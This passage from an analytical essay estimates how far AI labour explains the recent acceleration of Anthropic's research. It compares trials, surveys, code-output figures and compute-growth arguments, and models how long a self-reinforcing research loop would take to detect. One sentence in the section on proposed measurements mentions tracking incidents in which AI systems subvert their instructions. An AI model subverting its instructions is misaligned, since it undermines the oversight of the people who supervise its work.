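METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in research compute is included.

He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

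$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They then have K times as many ideas to test, so each additional chip is worth more. If chips stay at the same price, the most profitable response is to increase research compute K-fold too. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 from labour and a factor of K^0.45 from compute. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI labour and 36% for research compute, with the remaining 20% due to something else.

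The weak point is the price of compute, because a company that wants more for research has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If the price of an additional chip rises 2.5-fold with each doubling, the company's best response is about 30% as large on a logarithmic scale, and labour's share of the joint effect rises from 55% to 80%. But 0.55 may be too high a weight for labour. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of compute at about two thirds, based on what companies spend on it, which would leave AI labour with only about 27% of the total acceleration.

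Some of the staff interviews support Tadepalli. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, quotes one Anthropic researcher as saying they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Anthropic certainly had more compute. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But steady fourfold annual growth was already part of the old pace. Tadepalli's explanation requires research compute to have grown faster than before, which total spending can't show.

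METR and Tadepalli could also both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, it would be fair to credit AI with both the extra labour and the extra compute. But an r above one, as defined earlier, means that software progress accelerates on a fixed amount of compute, so only the extra labour counts towards it.

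### A late start on reasoning training

nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change of pace shouldn't be the same one that OpenAI went through in 2024. OpenAI had then begun to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Its pace roughly doubled and then stayed constant. Nobody credited coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's change came a year later and has about the same size and shape.

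If coding agents explain Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should have sped up again in 2026, because its staff also used them heavily. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models allows a rough check. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 155.1 in December, or 14.7 points a year, and then to 161.7 by late April 2026, or 18.2 points a year. The second rate is about 24% higher, but the interval for the last score alone extends about 3 points either way. The rate may therefore not have increased at all, and it clearly had not doubled again by April.

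This is decent evidence for nostalgebraist's reading of late 2025, and METR's view of that period is similar. But the check uses released models and ends six months before METR's data does. The explanation also predicts a single change of pace, while dprkay guesses that Anthropic was moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. If so, something kept speeding up progress after the new training method arrived. dprkay acknowledges that the scores are too noisy to confirm this.

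The next year should help separate these explanations. If Anthropic was just late to reasoning training, its pace should now level off, as OpenAI's did. If AI labour is the cause, the pace should respond whenever a better model goes into internal use, and other companies should show the same pattern.

### What a doubled pace implies about labour

Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping. The estimate is far more than twofold, for three reasons.

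First, researchers improve only the software, while training compute contributes to capabilities separately. Suppose software and compute each used to provide half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing as before, doubling total progress requires software to improve three times as fast, from half a unit to one and a half. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for other splits.

Second, labour is only one input to software progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise 4- to 9-fold for progress to rise 2- to 3-fold.

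Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the gain may need to be about tenfold. She adds that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

A tenfold gain here means that researchers get as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some work.

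The table applies the first two steps to several estimates of Anthropic's pace, assuming that AI labour caused the whole speed-up and that software and training compute previously contributed equally. The last column adds Tadepalli's assumption that research compute rises in step with labour.

| Pace relative to before | Speed-up in software progress | Labour gain, research compute as before | Labour gain, research compute in step |
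|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 4.6 | 21 | 4.6 |

Squaring a number also squares its error, so moderate uncertainty about the pace becomes large uncertainty about the gain in labour. Cotra's main point still holds, because the gain in labour is larger than the speed-up in every row. But the tenfold figure depends on a central estimate with large errors and on research compute having grown no faster than before, so it needs support from direct measurements of labour.

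### Measuring the labour directly

The best way to measure how much AI helps is a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers choose their own tasks, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval that also included zero.

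METR considers these results unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged participation further. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI saves the most time, much as a testing programme misses infections if the sickest people stay at home. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

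Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they depend on people's ability to imagine doing so. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the wording. People may be using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard when a plain chart would have been enough, which would explain the gap. With the same wording for each date, the median estimate of the increase in value was 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5-fold for March 2027.

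These answers are probably too high. In the early 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had actually slowed them down. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. Of seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more, METR could see the public work of two, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

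A third approach starts from the amount of code merged at Anthropic, where contributors merged 8 times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who says that some colleagues disagree with him, uses this figure to estimate the gain for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a simple model gives a 2.8-fold gain (8 to the power 0.5).

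The overall gain hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. It stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 whether the two are poor or good substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold rise in code output means that AI made coding much faster. In one version, coding is 23 times faster and takes up only 17% of their time. If they are good substitutes, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up would be enough to produce the same rise.

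The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research shrinks to about twofold. People may also be writing barely useful code because writing it is now so easy, or fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

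| Evidence | Period | Estimated gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, returning developers | Late 2025 | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6), speed on chosen tasks |
| METR's survey | March 2026 | 1.4 to 2, self-reported value |
| Anthropic's staff survey | March 2026 | 4, self-reported output |
| Kwa's estimate from code | April to June 2026 | about 2.5, research output |
| Cotra's calculation | Autumn 2026 | about 10, implied by the doubled pace |
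| Informal reports from Anthropic staff | Autumn 2026 | about 12 |

Some of the differences come from timing and from who was using which model. Anthropic's staff had better models than the open-source developers, and their code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to 8 times. The definitions differ too. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a true fourfold gain would be as useful to Anthropic as every employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time.

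We can check METR's 80% against these numbers by running Cotra's first two steps in reverse. A labour gain of 2.5 would raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.29, which would explain about a third of the observed speed-up. A gain of 4 would explain 56% of it, and a gain of about 6 would explain 80%. In Kwa's simple model, a gain of 6 would require 36 times as much code, unless AI had also begun to speed up the rest of the work.

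That may have happened by October, but no public evidence shows it. The labour evidence fits better with AI labour alone explaining around half of the acceleration. METR had data that outsiders can't see, so this mismatch is more a reason to want that data published than to reject METR's estimate.

### An estimator on the epidemic pattern

All this evidence could go into a single model built like EpiNow2. The model would start with candidate values for the hidden quantities, calculate the scores and survey results they would produce, and compare those with the real ones.

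| Part of the model | Epidemic | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quantities | Infections | Software efficiency A, research input L |
| Equation linking them | Renewal equation, with R | Growth equation, with λ and β |
| Delay | From infection to report | From first internal use to release |
| Changing measurement | Ascertainment | New benchmarks, exaggeration in surveys |

The growth equation is the one behind r, written with logarithms. Let G be the growth rate of A. Then

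$$\ln G_t = \ln\theta + \lambda \ln L_t - \beta \ln A_t, \qquad L_t = (H_t U_t)^{1-\varepsilon}\, C_t^{\,\varepsilon}$$

H is the number of researchers, U is the gain from AI, C is research compute and ε is the weight of compute. Two further equations connect these to the data:

$$S_i = c + k\,(\ln A_{t_i} + \ln T_i) + \text{error}, \qquad \ln Q_t = \ln U_t + b_t + \text{error}$$

S is a model's score on a capability index, and T is its training compute. The date t is when most staff could first use the model, though outsiders see the score only after the model's release. Q is the gain people report in surveys, and b is how much they exaggerate it.

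The data shows the pace of capabilities, and whether that pace has changed, far more precisely than it shows some other parts of this model. Constant errors in the surveys are harmless, just as constant ascertainment of cases is when estimating R. If people always report twice the true gain, θ absorbs the factor of two. But if the exaggeration grows over time, research input seems to grow faster than it does, and the estimate of r is too low.

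The conversion from index points to efficiency, k, is a bigger problem. If each point stands for twice as much efficiency as the analyst thinks, the true r is twice the estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. Some algorithmic improvements also help more at larger training scales, so the analyst can't cleanly separate A from T.

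The feedback estimate depends heavily on ε, the weight of compute, which past data barely constrains. Ho and Whitfill get an r of 0.96 using OpenAI's growth in staff and compute as the research input, with an ε of about 0.67. If compute then stops growing, only labour's weight of about one third still counts, and the feedback drops to about 0.32.

Under steady growth, an analyst can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. Estimating them separately requires a sudden change in research input. The immediate rise in pace shows λ, and the rate at which the pace fades as A rises shows β. Anthropic's speed-up is hard to use for this because a new training method would raise θ and produce the same jump in pace. If θ can change freely, the model can fit any history, and the prior determines how much of the change is attributed to feedback. The same problem arises in an epidemic model if ascertainment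 can change freely and there is no second source of data.

### How long r above one would stay hidden

A change of pace can show up quickly. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and starts to rise by 29. The company finishes one model a month, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the old trend is known exactly, three models give a 70% chance of confirming the change with 95% one-sided confidence, and four give a 94% chance. An outsider who sees each model three months late would need six or seven months. In practice, the old trend is uncertain, so confirming the change takes longer.

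An r above one means that the pace itself keeps rising, which takes much longer to see. Assume that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, so that the pace, measured as the growth rate of A, is proportional to A to the power λ − β. If an analyst measures the pace in two separate windows and A is F times as high in the second, the pace should have risen by a factor of F to the power λ − β.

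METR's 95% interval for the ratio of the new pace to the old, 1.5 to 2.8, is a rough guide to how precisely such a factor can be measured. The logarithms of its two ends differ by 0.62, and a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.16. To be distinguishable from no change, the logarithm of the ratio must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.31. If λ − β is 0.2, ln F must reach 0.31/0.2, or about 1.6, which means efficiency must rise about 4.8-fold between the windows.

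| λ | β | r | Rise in efficiency needed | Wait if efficiency triples each year | Wait if it rises ninefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | about 530-fold | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.8-fold | 1.4 years | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9-fold | 7 months | 3 months |

The first two rows have the same r, but one takes over a hundred times as much progress to detect as the other. The first row uses Forethought's median assumptions, under which r may well fall below one before anyone could confirm that it had been above one.

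The waits are measured from the middle of one window to the middle of the next. METR's windows lasted 19 and 12 months, so the middles of two such windows are more than a year apart unless the windows overlap. The shorter waits in the table would require much better data. The table's figures also correspond to only about an even chance of detection. For an 80% chance in the second row, efficiency has to rise about ninefold. METR's interval covers only errors in the scores. Treating the range from its alternative analyses, 1.1 to 2.9, as a 95% interval increases the error to 0.25 and the required rise in the second row to elevenfold.

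For comparison, a rise in R above one took 17 to 54 days to detect in the epidemic examples. An epidemic produces far more data, and an analyst looking for an r above one in AI research has to measure a change in the slope, not just the slope. These two factors explain more of the difference than late reports do. Detecting an r above one is even harder today because AI does only part of the research. Each time AI takes over more of it, the pace of research jumps, and a series of such jumps can look like an r above one for as long as the automation continues.

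Waiting for the curve to bend is therefore a poor way to get a warning, and it makes more sense to measure the parts of the equation separately.

### Measurements that would help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how much of AI research is automated and for the effects of that automation. The table shows what the most relevant metrics could add to the estimator.

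| Proposed metric | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Growth of human labour, H |
| How companies divide their compute | Whether research compute grew faster, as Tadepalli argues |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital | The weight of compute, ε |
| How researchers divide their time | How far faster coding speeds up research |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | The gain from AI, U, without self-reports |
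| Staff surveys | How U changes between trials |
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Which tasks AI could take over next |

Chan and colleagues consider the first three relatively easy for companies to track, and outsiders can already make rough estimates of headcount and compute from public sources. The division of compute seems most worth collecting, since it could settle much of the disagreement over Anthropic's speed-up. The spending share is less conclusive, because it equals ε only if companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes.

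Measuring how researchers spend their time would test Kwa's calculation. If they still spend half their time coding, AI has made coding about eight times as fast. If they spend a sixth of their time coding, AI has made it over twenty times as fast, and something else now limits their research.

Other metrics in the proposal, such as incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions, track how well people supervise AI's work. These matter for safety but are of little use for estimating r. An exception is how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, which could show whether it is moving from writing code to choosing what to research.

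Governments could collect some of these numbers confidentially and publish totals for the industry. That would protect trade secrets, but totals can hide a change at one company, as the pooled ECI did.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic has published a first snapshot and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the numbers. One snapshot can't show acceleration, just as one day's case count can't show whether an epidemic is growing, so the measurements need to be repeated with the same definitions.

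METR recommends that surveys ask about the value of people's work instead of their speed, and prioritize managers or productivity researchers over the individual staff who use the tools. It also suggests asking respondents how much they would need to be paid to give up AI access for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. Trials could assign fixed tasks, so that developers can't hold back the ones where AI helps most. They could also have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This prevents people from picking tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

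None of this determines how much compute limits research. Ho and Whitfill propose testing that by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. In company data, compute and labour rise and fall together, which makes ε hard to estimate. Random budgets would remove that correlation. This is probably the most useful experiment on the list, since ε affects both how much of the current speed-up can be attributed to AI labour and whether r could exceed one with fixed compute.

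They also suggest testing how much software progress comes from better training data. If the share is large, a software-driven explosion is less likely. A third set of experiments would check whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers can make progress with little compute. The final check requires a training run as large as those of the leading companies, so hardly anyone else could do it.

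β would remain the hardest part to measure. An experiment lasting a few months can show how progress responds to more labour or compute, but not how much harder the next improvements will be to find.
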